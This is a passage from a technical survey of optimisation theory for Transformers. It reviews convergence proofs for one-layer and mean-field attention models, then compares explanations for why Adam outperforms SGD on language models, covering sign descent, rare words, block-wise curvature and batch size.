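The initialisation matters because if a and b started with equal size but opposite signs, the flow would approach a = b = 0, where the gradient vanishes and every prediction is zero.

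With more dimensions, a becomes a matrix and the equations no longer have such a simple solution. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett instead prove a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which bounds the gradient from below along the path:

‖∇f‖² ≥ μ(f − f*), with μ > 0,

where f* is the lowest possible loss. The gradient can then vanish only at a global minimum, even though the loss is not convex, and the gap f − f* shrinks exponentially. In one dimension with a small σ, μ is 4λ²Γσ², so a tiny initialisation weakens the guarantee.

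After training, the layer responds to a prompt with M examples by predicting

ŷ = x_q · Γ⁻¹ (1/M) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, where Γ = (1 + 1/N)Λ + (tr Λ/N)I.

Here tr Λ is the sum of the input variances and I is the identity matrix. The average of yᵢxᵢ is the direction in which gradient descent would move from w = 0 to fit the prompt's examples, and Γ⁻¹ rescales it. The trained layer thus takes one step of gradient descent on the prompt each time it makes a prediction. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that such a layer minimises its training loss by implementing one gradient step on the prompt, but does not show that training finds this minimum.

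The exact solution also shows where the learned procedure fails. In the example with N = 20, predictions are about 9% too small however long the test prompt is, because the weights still contain a correction for the short training prompts. If the examples in a test prompt are twice as large as those in training, predictions are four times too large, but ordinary least squares would be unaffected. Training on prompts with varying covariance does not fix this. When Zhang, Frei and Bartlett draw each input's variance from an exponential distribution, the average prediction on long prompts is a third of the correct value.

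They also trained larger models built like GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on the same kind of task. These models performed better under changes in variance, especially after training on varied prompts, but still fell short of least squares at the largest scale tested. The weakness therefore partly remains in deeper models with a softmax.

### Softmax attention in one layer

In *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) keep the softmax but let attention depend only on position. The training targets come from a teacher, a fixed function that computes each output by averaging K chosen input positions and applying a fixed matrix V*, possibly followed by a simple nonlinearity. A convolutional layer with average pooling is one example. The student is one attention layer with a merged key-query matrix. Its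 inputs are independent standard normal vectors, and it learns by gradient descent from zero weights on the average squared error.

The symmetry of this set-up reduces the problem to three numbers. The first is the scale of the value matrix, which always remains a multiple of V*. The other two set the attention logits, one for the positions the teacher uses and one for the rest. The teacher gives unused positions a weight of exactly zero, which a softmax can reach only if the gap between the two logits becomes infinite. Gradient descent widens this gap only as the logarithm of the number of steps T.

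As a result, the excess loss (the loss above the unavoidable noise in the targets) falls as 1/T. The theorem bounds it above and below by constant multiples of KD⁴/(ηT), where D is the number of positions, so this rate is exact up to a constant. The learning rate η must also shrink at least as fast as D^(−5/2) as D grows. At the largest learning rate the theorem allows, doubling the sequence length multiplies the steps needed for a given excess loss by about 90.

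Zhang, Zhao and colleagues justify position-only attention by experiment. When they trained a layer without this restriction, the parts that the restriction removes barely changed. The predicted 1/T decline also appeared when they trained on fresh random batches of 100 examples.

A different task leads to attention that does not single out a few positions. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, give the model n examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ of +1 or −1, and ask for the vector θ that separates the two classes. With zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ, the loss on the prompt is

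ℓ(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ exp(−θ · zᵢ).

Dividing its gradient by the loss itself gives

∇ℓ(θ)/ℓ(θ) = −Σᵢ aᵢzᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(−θ · zᵢ) / Σᵣ exp(−θ · zᵣ).

The aᵢ are softmax weights with attention logits −θ · zᵢ, so one attention layer can compute a step of normalised gradient descent exactly, and L layers can compute L steps.

To show that training finds this solution, Zhang and Cao train one layer with a merged key-query matrix to copy an ordinary gradient step with learning rate α. The inputs are normal with variance σ² in each of d dimensions, n is at least of order d², and the starting vector θ is random with length one. Starting from zero weights, training again reduces to a few numbers, in this case two, which converge exponentially to values close to those of a normalised step with learning rate α·exp(σ²/2).

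Zhang and Cao suggest that the layer has discovered an algorithm different from its teacher's. In high dimensions, though, ℓ(θ) is close to exp(σ²/2) for almost every random starting vector, so the two kinds of step nearly coincide on the training data, which could also explain the result. The difference appears when the trained layer is applied repeatedly and the loss on the prompt falls. Zhang and Cao prove that this looped model finds the right direction with an error of order log n/(αL) + d/n, up to logarithmic factors in the second term. The model's depth comes from copying one trained layer, and the theorem does not cover training several layers together.

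### Attention that learns after the output layer

Some theorems apply to networks trained one part at a time. For ordinary feedforward networks, it is often enough to take a single gradient step on the first layer and then fully train the output layer. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, prove that the equivalent order fails for a small Transformer.

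Their task is to decide whether a string contains a particular symbol s from an alphabet of d symbols. The strings are random and can have any length. The model has one softmax head and a linear output,

F = Σᵢ γᵢβᵢ − 1,

where γᵢ is the total attention on symbol i and βᵢ is its output weight. The target is +1 if s occurs and −1 if it does not. A good solution sets βₛ = 2 and the other output weights to zero, and puts nearly all the attention on s whenever it appears. Without such focused attention, one occurrence of s in a long string would hardly affect the output.

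If αᵢ is the attention logit for symbol i, then

∂F/∂αᵢ = γᵢ(βᵢ − Σⱼ γⱼβⱼ).

When all the output weights are equal, the bracket is zero and the attention does not change. Random output weights produce a gradient, but it does not reliably point towards s. Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that if attention takes the first step from a uniform start, for some choice of s no later training of the output layer can bring the loss below a fixed positive constant. Training only the attention or only the output layer also fails.

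A three-phase schedule succeeds for every s. It takes one step on the output weights, takes one step on the attention, and then trains the output further. The theorem requires a very large learning rate for the attention step. With 50 symbols, a target loss of 0.01 and a learning rate of 10 in the first phase, that rate has to be more than 50,000.

Ordinary training, which updates all the weights at once, followed the same order in their experiments. With 50 symbols, the output weights started to separate before the attention began to move noticeably, around step 31. The attention had almost settled by step 127. The three-phase schedule matched ordinary training on five of six small tasks. On the sixth, detecting two symbols together with four heads, the schedule reached 93% accuracy and ordinary training reached 99%. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that with several heads, some start with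 useful output weights by chance and do not need the first phase. Their theorem explains why attention can lag, but it does not describe ordinary training.

### Residual connections and very wide layers

Other proofs allow an arbitrary fixed dataset but need either a very large model or a favourable starting point. In *Unraveling the Gradient Descent Dynamics of Transformers*, Song, Han and colleagues (2024) study one softmax layer with several heads and separate key and query matrices. They prove that gradient descent from a suitable initialisation can bring the squared training error to zero at an exponential rate if the number of heads times the length of the token vectors is at least the number of tokens in the training set.

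A layer as large as one in the smaller Olmo 3 would satisfy this condition for at most 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 tokens, whereas SmolLM3 trained on 11.2 trillion. A model as wide as the theorem requires can fit its data by adjusting the value matrices alone, so the proof explains little about how attention learns. When Song and colleagues train only the queries and keys, training with softmax attention can stop at a suboptimal point.

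Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) add a feed-forward layer and residual connections in *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent on Learning Transformers with Residual Connections*. They prove that the squared error shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step if the initial weights meet certain conditions. The guaranteed speed depends on the smallest singular value of the attention layer's output, including the residual connection. A singular value near zero means that some direction is almost missing from that output, which makes errors that depend on that direction hard to correct in the later layers.

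An example with two tokens, (1, 0) and (0, 1), shows the effect. If attention is uniform and the value matrix is the identity, both positions receive the average, (0.5, 0.5). The two outputs form a matrix with singular values 1 and 0, so the guaranteed speed is zero. A residual connection adds back the original tokens, giving (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), which raises the singular values to 2 and 1.

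This gives a reason why residual connections would speed up training, and one-layer models did converge faster with them in Qin and colleagues' experiments. But a guaranteed speed of zero does not prove that training stalls without them. The analysis also leaves out normalisation, which changes the size of the same vectors.

### The weights as a distribution

Mean-field theory takes the number of heads to infinity and follows a distribution ρ over the possible weights of a head, rather than each head individually. *A Mean-Field Theory of Transformers* (Liu and Herty, 2026) uses this description to identify what changes when a model has more than one layer.

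The output of one layer is an average over its heads. If Ψ(θ) is the contribution of a head with weights θ, the output is

y(ρ) = y₀ + ∫ Ψ(θ) dρ(θ).

Mixing two distributions in equal parts gives an output halfway between their outputs. With a convex loss such as squared error, the loss of the mixture is at most the average of the two losses. The problem is therefore convex in the distribution ρ and has no bad local minima, even though the loss is not convex in the weights of any single head.

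Liu and Herty add weight decay and a small amount of random noise to gradient flow, and prove that it converges exponentially to the global optimum of the corresponding regularised loss. As the noise goes to zero, this optimum approaches the minimum of the loss with weight decay. The proof requires a logarithmic Sobolev inequality, which stops the noisy weights from getting trapped for long in separate regions and holds when the weight decay is strong enough.

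A second layer destroys the convexity. Take an input with a single token equal to 1 and a target of 1. Attention over one token returns that token's value, so a layer whose heads have an average value weight of m multiplies the token by 1 + m. With one layer, the loss is ½m², which is convex. With two layers that share the same heads, it is

½((1 + m)² − 1)².

This loss is zero at m = 0 and m = −2 but ½ at their midpoint, m = −1, so averaging two perfect solutions now gives a bad one.

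For deep models, Liu and Herty prove convergence only when training starts close to the optimum. Their argument uses the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how a small gradient step changes the model's outputs. As long as the kernel's smallest eigenvalue stays above zero, gradient flow can reduce an error in any direction. The kernel changes as the weights move, so the proof keeps the weights near their initial values by requiring the initial excess loss to be below a threshold. This threshold scales roughly as the fourth power of the kernel's smallest initial eigenvalue. Liu and Herty assume without proof that the kernel changes smoothly enough for this argument.

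Gao, Cao and colleagues (2024) reach a seemingly stronger result in an earlier paper, *Global Convergence in Training Large-Scale Transformers*. They let both width and depth grow and give each layer its own distribution of weights. They assume that training converges to some limit, that the weights stay bounded, and that at some depth the final distribution covers a wide enough range of weights. Under these assumptions, they conclude that gradient flow with a little weight decay eventually brings the loss close to zero.

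The last assumption largely replaces the convexity used for one layer. If nearly every useful kind of head is already present and no small change to any of them lowers the loss, then no missing head could lower it much either. Gao and colleagues give informal reasons for these assumptions, leave the verification to later work, and give no rate of convergence. Liu and Herty prove convergence for deep models, but only from a good starting point. They say it remains open whether deep Transformers always reach a global optimum in this limit or can get stuck in bad local minima.

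### The assumptions beside a real run

| Result | Layers | Attention | Key and query matrices | Data | Loss | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Frei and Bartlett | 1 | Linear | Merged | Normal inputs, linear labels | Squared | Gradient flow |
| Song and colleagues | 1 | Softmax, several heads | Separate | Fixed dataset, small relative to the model | Squared | Gradient descent |
| Gao and colleagues | Many, in the limit | General, including softmax | Merged in the main example | Bounded inputs, smooth targets | Squared, with weight decay | Gradient flow |
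| Qin and colleagues | 1, with feed-forward layer | Softmax, one head | Separate | Fixed dataset | Squared | Gradient descent |
| Zhang, Zhao and colleagues | 1 | Softmax over positions only | Merged | Normal inputs, teacher's outputs | Squared | Gradient descent |
| Zhang and Cao | 1, then looped | Softmax, one head | Merged | Normal inputs, two classes | Squared distance to a gradient step | Gradient descent |
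| Liu and Herty, one layer | 1 | Softmax, infinitely many heads | Separate | Bounded inputs | Convex, with weight decay | Gradient flow with added noise |
| Liu and Herty, deep | Infinitely many | Softmax, infinitely many heads | Separate | Bounded inputs | Squared | Gradient flow |
| Han and Ghoshdastidar | 1 | Softmax, one head | Merged into one vector | Random strings of any length | Squared | Gradient descent in three phases |
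| Olmo 3, smaller model | 32 | Softmax, 32 heads per layer | Separate | Text | Next-token cross-entropy | AdamW on random batches |

Merging the key and query matrices changes the training dynamics. In the one-dimensional regression example, separate weights would make the prediction depend on a product of three numbers instead of two, so gradient flow would follow a different path.

The proofs differ from practice most consistently in their choice of optimiser. None covers AdamW, and the main theorems use exact gradients. Gradient flow has no learning rate, so results about it cannot explain warmup or predict the learning rate at which a run diverges. The theorems for gradient descent do limit the learning rate, but the limits depend on constants of the simplified problem.

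### Mechanisms to test in larger models

The main argument for studying solvable cases is that they isolate mechanisms researchers can look for in models too complex to solve. In work on in-context regression, for example, *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) reports experiments in which a trained linear-attention layer matched one step of gradient descent almost perfectly, and extends the comparison to deeper, nonlinear models. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett later proved that training leads to such a solution in the one-layer case.

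Induction heads, which researchers have found in trained language models, connect the theory more closely to language. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" appears again, the head makes "Lovelace" more likely. According to Zhang and Cao's summary, Eshaan Nichani and colleagues proved in 2024 that the gradients of attention weights recover the data's hidden causal graph, which records the earlier tokens that each token depends on. When each token depends only on the one before it, the graph links each token to the previous one, and an induction head needs that link.

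Han and Ghoshdastidar also cite some evidence on the order of learning. In experiments from 2023, Alberto Bietti and colleagues trained all parts of a small Transformer together. The induction head formed more slowly than the model's knowledge of which tokens generally follow which, as one would expect if attention can only learn once the output layer is informative. Researchers could test this in a large language model by saving its weights frequently early in training and measuring when each part starts to change. A delay in the attention layers would support the mechanism, though the theorem does not predict how long the delay should last in a model with many layers and heads.

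## Why Adam beats stochastic gradient descent on Transformers

None of the proofs about small Transformers in the last section covers AdamW, and worst-case bounds for smooth losses cannot show that Adam is better than SGD. In practice, Adam usually reaches a much lower loss than SGD when training Transformers on the same amount of text, though SGD often does as well or better on convolutional image classifiers. Researchers have offered several explanations since 2019, but later experiments suggest that none of them is complete.

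### Steepest descent under a chosen norm

The direction of steepest descent depends on how one measures the length of a step. Near the current weights, a step s changes the loss by about g · s, where g is the gradient. If the ordinary Euclidean length of s may be at most η, the best choice is s = −ηg/‖g‖, which is the direction of gradient descent. The maximum norm instead measures a step by its largest entry, ‖s‖∞ = maxᵢ |sᵢ|. Each entry can then take any value from −η to η regardless of the others, and gᵢsᵢ is lowest at

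sᵢ = −η sign(gᵢ).

Adam's first step almost matches a step of sign descent, which uses only the sign of each weight's gradient. Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap* that the two methods match exactly at every step if β₁, β₂ and ε are all zero, because Adam then divides the gradient for each weight by the gradient's absolute value.

The quadratic loss f(x, y) = 50x² + ½y² has curvatures 100 and 1. The table shows gradient descent with η = 0.01 (1/L) and sign descent with η = 0.03, both starting from x = y = 1.

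| Step | x and y under gradient descent | Loss | x and y under sign descent | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 50.5 | 1 and 1 | 50.5 |
| 1 | 0 and 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.97 and 0.97 | 47.5 |
| 10 | 0 and 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.70 and 0.70 | 24.7 |
| 33 | 0 and 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 34 | 0 and 0.71 | 0.25 | −0.02 and −0.02 | 0.020 |
| 200 | 0 and 0.13 | 0.009 | −0.02 and −0.02 | 0.020 |

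Gradient descent reduces the steep coordinate to zero at once and has the lower loss for the first 30 steps, but it shrinks the flat coordinate by only 1% per step. Sign descent brings both coordinates to 0.01 in 33 steps because curvature does not affect the size of its steps. Both coordinates then alternate between 0.01 and −0.02 unless the learning rate falls.

Sign descent has a much larger advantage when most of the loss lies in flat directions. With 10,000 flat coordinates instead of one, the loss starts at 5,050. After 33 steps it is about 2,576 under gradient descent and 0.5 under sign descent.

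For sign descent to help, the steep and flat directions also have to line up with individual weights. Rotating the quadratic by 45 degrees gives f = 25(x + y)² + ¼(x − y)², which has the same two curvatures. At (1.015, −0.985) both gradient entries are positive, so sign descent with η = 0.03 moves to (0.985, −1.015). Both entries are negative there, so the next step returns to the first point. Sign descent keeps alternating between the two points and the loss stays at about 1.02, whereas gradient descent works as well as it did before the rotation. An explanation of Adam's advantage therefore has to show why the steep and flat directions of a Transformer's loss line up with its weights.

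### Heavy-tailed gradient noise

One early explanation for Adam's advantage was gradient noise. In *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?*, Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues (2019) held two networks at their initial weights and measured the gradient noise on each batch. For ResNet50, a convolutional image classifier, the size of the noise stayed close to its average. For BERT, a Transformer language model, some batches had noise far above the average, and the estimated variance had not settled after ten million samples.

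If the gradient noise has infinite variance, a single SGD step with any fixed learning rate makes the expected squared gradient infinite, even on the loss ½x². Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues proved that SGD with clipping still converges if the average of ‖g − ∇f‖^α is finite for some α between 1 and 2, where g is the stochastic gradient and ∇f is the true gradient. The gradient then shrinks as T^(−(α − 1)/(3α − 2)), where T is the number of steps. Making it ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many steps at α = 2 (finite variance) and 100,000 times as many at α = 1.5.

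Clipping the whole gradient sped up SGD on BERT but did not close the gap with Adam. Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues then clipped each entry separately, at a threshold based on that entry's recent size, and this method outperformed Adam on BERT. The result suggested that Adam's advantage comes from scaling each weight's update separately as well as from robustness to large gradients.

Gradient noise does not seem to cause the gap between Adam and SGD on language tasks. Kunstner, Chen and colleagues removed the noise by increasing the batch size up to the whole dataset on two image tasks and three language tasks, tuning the learning rate separately at each size. The gap on the language tasks remained or grew. Larger batches helped Adam make more progress per step, but beyond a certain size they hardly helped SGD.

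They also tried replacing Adam with simpler methods. Sign descent with momentum could do worse than SGD at small batch sizes, but when each step used the full dataset, it closed most of the gap between SGD and Adam and beat Adam on some tasks. Normalised gradient descent, which keeps the gradient's direction but fixes the length of the step, helped less. Adam's advantage without noise therefore comes mainly from changing the direction of the step.

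Each full-batch step takes a lot of compute, so these experiments may describe only the beginning of training. They also leave open whether heavy-tailed noise affects SGD at small batch sizes. But they show that a large gap between Adam and SGD can exist without gradient noise.

### Rare words

Text has a property that could produce the quadratic with many flat directions. By Zipf's law, the kth most frequent word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) illustrate the effect with one weight wₖ per word and the loss

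f = Σₖ ½πₖwₖ²,

where πₖ is the frequency of word k. The curvature for each word equals its frequency, so the most frequent word limits the learning rate of gradient descent. A word that is 100 times rarer is in the position of the flat coordinate in the table. Sign descent moves every wₖ by η, whatever the word's frequency.

Imbalance alone does little harm if the rare classes make up little of the data. With two classes in a ratio of 99 to 1, slow learning on the rare class affects only 1% of the examples. But under Zipf's law with 50,000 words, the 49,900 words outside the 100 most frequent make up about 54% of the text.

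When Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model, SGD made little or no progress on the least frequent words, while Adam improved on words of every frequency. They then created a similar imbalance in image data by adding about 10,000 classes with five examples each to the ten digits of MNIST. They made these examples by copying existing images and putting a barcode in the corner. The new classes made up half of the data, and gradient descent made almost no progress on them. Adam also outperformed SGD on a subset of ImageNet in which the frequency of the kth most common class was proportional to 1/k. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss improved SGD's performance.

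Kunstner and Bach (2025) calculate the size of the effect in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*. Their model predicts the next word from the current one, using a d × d weight matrix and squared error, where d is the number of distinct words. Gradient descent with η = 1/π₁ multiplies the error for the kth most frequent word by 1 − 1/k at each step, so after t steps it has learned roughly the t most frequent words. Those words make up about log t / log d of the text. Reducing the excess loss to a fraction δ of its starting value therefore takes about d^(1−δ) steps.

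Sign descent is limited by oscillation instead. The d weights for each current word end up oscillating by about η, which adds an error of order dη². Keeping this error small requires η of order 1/√d, so reaching the solution takes on the order of √d steps. For δ = 0.1, increasing the vocabulary from 10,000 to 100,000 words multiplies the number of steps by about 8 for gradient descent and 3 for sign descent. If word frequencies fell as 1/k² instead, the number of steps would stop growing with d for gradient descent but would still grow as √d for sign descent. Kunstner and Bach's predictions came close to measurements on real text with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, though only for this linear model and without gradient noise.

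Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues do not claim that rare words are the only cause, and Adam can beat SGD even when there are no rare words to predict. In *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization*, Tomihari and Sato (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The two possible answers were almost equally common, yet SGD reduced the training loss much more slowly than Adam.

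### Curvature and gradients that differ between blocks

Another explanation is based on differences between the parts of a Transformer. In *Why Transformers Need Adam*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) estimated the eigenvalues of the full Hessian and found similar distributions in convolutional networks and Transformers. They then estimated the eigenvalues separately for each block of weights, such as the token embeddings or the query matrix of one layer. The distributions differed widely between blocks in Transformers but were similar across blocks in convolutional networks.

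The rotated quadratic helps explain this distinction. SGD uses the same learning rate for every block, so the steepest block limits the step size for all the others. Adam can give blocks different step sizes, but it cannot do the same for arbitrary directions that mix many weights. The full set of eigenvalues does not show whether the curvature differs between blocks or along these mixed directions.

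Zhang, Chen and colleagues used the average difference between blocks at initialisation as a score to predict how badly SGD will do. The score was about 0.1 for two convolutional networks, 53 for BERT, 83 for GPT-2 and 286 for ViT-base, a vision Transformer. MLP-Mixer, an image network without attention, scored 35, and SGD lagged behind Adam on it too. For a pretrained GPT-2 model, the score was only 19, and SGD eventually reached a similar loss to Adam in fine-tuning.

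The score is highest for ViT-base, where the evidence for it is also weakest. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report that SGD did significantly worse than Adam on ViT-base, but Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues found that the two performed similarly when they trained vision Transformers on ImageNet with balanced classes. Differences in the training recipe may explain the disagreement, and a score computed from the network before training cannot capture them.

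Tomihari and Sato add that gradients also differ in size between blocks, and tend to be larger where the curvature is high. Their bound for gradient descent depends on the average curvature of the blocks, weighted by each block's share of the squared gradient. Their bound for sign descent uses an average weighted by each block's share of the parameters. Suppose one block has 1% of the parameters, 99% of the squared gradient and a curvature of 100, while the rest of the model has a curvature of 1. The average is then about 99 for gradient descent and about 2 for sign descent.

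The two bounds measure the remaining gradient in different norms, so these averages do not directly imply a fiftyfold speedup. Tomihari and Sato note that a comparison in the Euclidean norm is less favourable to sign descent. Their theory and experiments also cover only fine-tuning, where the weights stay within a limited region.

*Toward Understanding Why Adam Converges Faster Than SGD for Transformers* (Pan and Li, 2023) compares the curvature along each optimiser's steps. Curvature was much higher along SGD's steps than along those of adaptive methods such as Adam, and a small fraction of the weights caused most of that high curvature. The paper describes how Adam helps but does not identify what makes those weights different.

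### The effect of batch size

All these explanations assume that SGD does poorly on Transformers. In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) looked for settings where SGD does well. They trained a 160-million-weight language model on 1.3 billion tokens and tuned the learning rate and momentum. SGD matched Adam at a batch size of 64 sequences but fell far behind at 1,024.

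With a fixed number of tokens, the larger batch allows only a sixteenth as many steps. Srećković and colleagues therefore also compared runs with the same number of steps. They found that SGD kept improving with longer training and could match or beat Adam if the batch was small enough. It beat Adam on a model with 410 million weights using batches of 8 sequences, and on one with 1 billion weights using batches of 16. They conclude that SGD's critical batch size, beyond which increasing the batch size no longer reduces the number of steps proportionally, is close to 1.

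Sign-based methods gain more from large batches than SGD does. Suppose the noise in a single example's gradient is normally distributed, and the true gradient for a weight is 1% of the noise's standard deviation. At batch size 1, the measured gradient has the correct sign barely more than half the time, so sign descent moves the weight in the right direction by an average of only 0.8% of the learning rate η per step. The average rises to 8% at batch size 100 and 68% at 10,000. The average SGD step is the same at all three batch sizes. A larger batch makes the SGD step less noisy, but curvature still limits how far the learning rate can rise.

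Adam's β₂ setting complicates the comparison at small batch sizes. Srećković and colleagues kept β₂ at 0.95, so a gradient's weight in the running average v halves after about 14 steps. That is nearly 7,000 sequences at a batch size of 512 but only 14 at a batch size of 1. Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, propose keeping this half-life constant in tokens, which would change β₂ from 0.95 at a batch size of 512 to 0.9999 at a batch size of 1.

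With this correction, Adam trained well at a batch size of 1. On a model with 1.3 billion weights, it did better than AdamW with standard settings at a batch size of 512, and SGD without momentum matched AdamW. But the AdamW baseline used settings from the literature, whereas SGD used the best of four learning rates. On a model with 124 million weights, for which Marek and colleagues tuned every optimiser's learning rate, SGD at a batch size of 1 did slightly worse than AdamW at 512.

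These results do not make SGD practical for large runs, which use much larger batches. The 410-million-weight run used about 16,000 tokens per batch, while SmolLM3 used 144 times as many to keep hundreds of processors busy. But the results do mean that a theory has to explain why Adam's advantage depends on batch size. Rare words and differences between blocks cannot explain this on their own, because they are present at every batch size.

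### The June 2026 study

In June 2026, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues tested the explanations against each other in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*. They trained Transformers and other networks on text, images, DNA and molecules, tuned the learning rate and momentum for both optimisers, and compared the final training loss of the best runs. Most runs used warmup, a decaying learning rate and gradient clipping, and the main experiments did not use weight decay. To limit the hyperparameter search, they usually set Adam's β₁ and β₂ to the same value.

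Adam can outperform SGD even without attention. On a 50-million-weight Transformer trained on a billion tokens of text with a batch size of 1,024, SGD's loss was about 8% higher than Adam's. The difference was about 10% when gated convolutions, which mix nearby tokens without comparing queries and keys, replaced all the attention layers.

Adam's advantage did not require rare words either. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues trained a Transformer on the human genome with a vocabulary of five tokens, the four DNA bases and a marker for unknown positions. The bases are almost equally common, yet SGD's loss was about 11% higher than Adam's. In predicting a number that describes a molecule, a task with no classes, SGD's loss was about 20% higher.

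SGD can also beat Adam when a Transformer is trained on data with rare classes. ImageNet-21K contains about 19,000 image classes whose frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law. A vision Transformer trained on it with a batch size of 256 reached about 12% lower loss with SGD than with Adam. The researchers repeated the earlier experiment on ImageNet with class frequencies proportional to 1/k and reproduced Adam's advantage. They then reduced that advantage by about 93% by adding gradient clipping and updating the design of the vision Transformer. Whether rare classes slow SGD therefore depends on the model design and training recipe.

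To locate the problem within the language model, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues trained some layers with Adam and the rest with SGD.

| Layers trained with Adam | Training loss | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.995 | 0% |
| Normalisation | 3.962 | 11% |
| Token embeddings | 3.891 | 33% |
| Output layer | 3.780 | 69% |
| Normalisation and output layer | 3.737 | 83% |
| Normalisation, output layer and embeddings | 3.719 | 88% |
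| All | 3.683 | 100% |

The output layer has a row of weights for every token in the vocabulary, so the rare-word explanation predicts the greatest difficulty there. The table supports that explanation for text, although the genome result rules it out as a general explanation. The table also shows that about an eighth of the gap remains in the attention and feed-forward layers.

On ImageNet-21K, SGD works better than Adam for ResNet50, but Adam works better for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with features borrowed from vision Transformers. In another experiment, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues kept the data fixed and added three of those features to ResNet50 one after another: layer normalisation, which rescales each example separately instead of using statistics from the whole batch; GeLU, a smooth replacement for ReLU, the function that sets negative values to zero; and depthwise convolution,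 which processes each channel of the image separately.

| Network | Adam's loss | SGD's loss | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6.133 | 5.337 | SGD, by 13.0% |
| With layer normalisation | 7.725 | 7.162 | SGD, by 7.3% |
| With GeLU as well | 6.275 | 6.306 | Adam, by 0.5% |
| With depthwise convolutions as well | 6.071 | 6.791 | Adam, by 11.9% |
| ConvNeXt | 5.955 | 6.880 | Adam, by 15.5% |

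None of the three changes put Adam ahead by itself, but together they shifted the difference in loss by about 2.5 times the sum of their separate effects. The search covered only three learning rates for each optimiser, each ten times the last. This makes the near-tie in the third row uncertain, but it is unlikely to explain a swing from 13% in SGD's favour to 12% in Adam's. The result is consistent with Francesco Orabona's 2020 suggestion that network designs have evolved alongside Adam, with designers keeping the changes that worked with their usual optimiser.

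Batch size had the most regular effect. With a fixed number of training examples, larger batches shifted the advantage from SGD towards Adam for every kind of data. The crossover batch size, at which Adam overtakes SGD, was largest for ImageNet-21K, whether or not the network was a Transformer. There was no crossover in the range tested for the genome data, where Adam was ahead even at a batch size of 1, or for ResNet50, where SGD was still ahead at 65,536.

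Part of SGD's lead at small batches comes from tying β₁ to β₂. When Zhang, Islamov and colleagues tuned the two separately on text, Adam roughly matched SGD with β₂ = 0.999 at a batch size of 16 and β₂ = 0.9999 at a batch size of 1, in line with the rule of Marek and colleagues. Even a slowly changing v gives each weight its own learning rate, so Zhang, Islamov and colleagues go too far when they argue that Adam essentially becomes SGD as β₂ approaches 1.

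### A model of the crossover

The study also models the crossover mathematically by comparing upper bounds for two simpler methods. Normalised SGD with momentum stands in for SGD with clipping, and sign descent with momentum stands in for Adam. Each method has a smoothness constant for its own norm. For normalised SGD, this is L₂, the usual L. For sign descent, it is L∞, which limits the total absolute change in the gradient entries when no weight moves by more than a given amount. On a quadratic whose directions of curvature line up with the individual weights, L₂ is the largest curvature and L∞ is the sum of the curvatures. The ratio r = L∞/L₂ lies between 1, when one curvature dominates, and the number of weights d, when all are equal.

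Subtracting the bound for normalised SGD from the bound for sign descent leaves three terms. Two of them come from noise and always favour normalised SGD, and neither grows with the batch size B. The third is

cB(L∞^(3/4)/d^(1/4) − L₂^(3/4)),

where c is positive and depends on the starting loss, the noise and the number of training examples. It favours sign descent if r^(3/4) is below d^(1/4), which means r < d^(1/3). For d = 1,000 the threshold is 10, and for 50 million weights it is about 370.

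When r is below the threshold, increasing the batch size steadily improves sign descent relative to normalised SGD. Sign descent is either ahead at every batch size or overtakes once the batch is large enough, depending on the noise, the starting loss and the length of training. When r is above the threshold, normalised SGD is ahead at every batch size. With 1,000 weights and curvatures that fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, r is about 7.5, so sign descent wins for large enough batches. If the curvatures fall more slowly, as 1, 1/√2, 1/√3 and so on, r is about 62 and normalised SGD always wins.

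This conflicts with the noiseless analysis of Kunstner and Bach, in which sign descent has the advantage only when frequencies, and hence curvatures, fall slowly. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues attribute the difference to gradient noise, which their model includes. But their bounds are also on different quantities, the sum of the absolute gradient entries for sign descent and the gradient's Euclidean length for normalised SGD. For a gradient with entries of equal size, the sum is √d times the length. Dividing the first bound by √d to correct for this raises the threshold from d^(1/3) to d, which r never exceeds, so the cube root is partly a result of the choice of norms.

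Zhang, Islamov and colleagues never measured r on a network, so the model fits their experiments only after the fact. They placed ResNet50 above the threshold because SGD stayed ahead, and the other networks below it because Adam overtook SGD or led throughout. The model does rule out one pattern, in which Adam leads at small batch sizes and SGD at large ones, and none of their experiments showed it. It also predicts that above the threshold SGD's lead is smallest at a batch size proportional to the sixth root of the number of training examples, so 64 times as much data should double that batch size.

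A stronger test would be to estimate r before training and use it to predict which networks have a crossover. Researchers would have to estimate L₂ and L∞ near the weights a training run visits, because neither is finite over the whole space of a Transformer's weights.

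## How curvature adjusts to the learning rate during training

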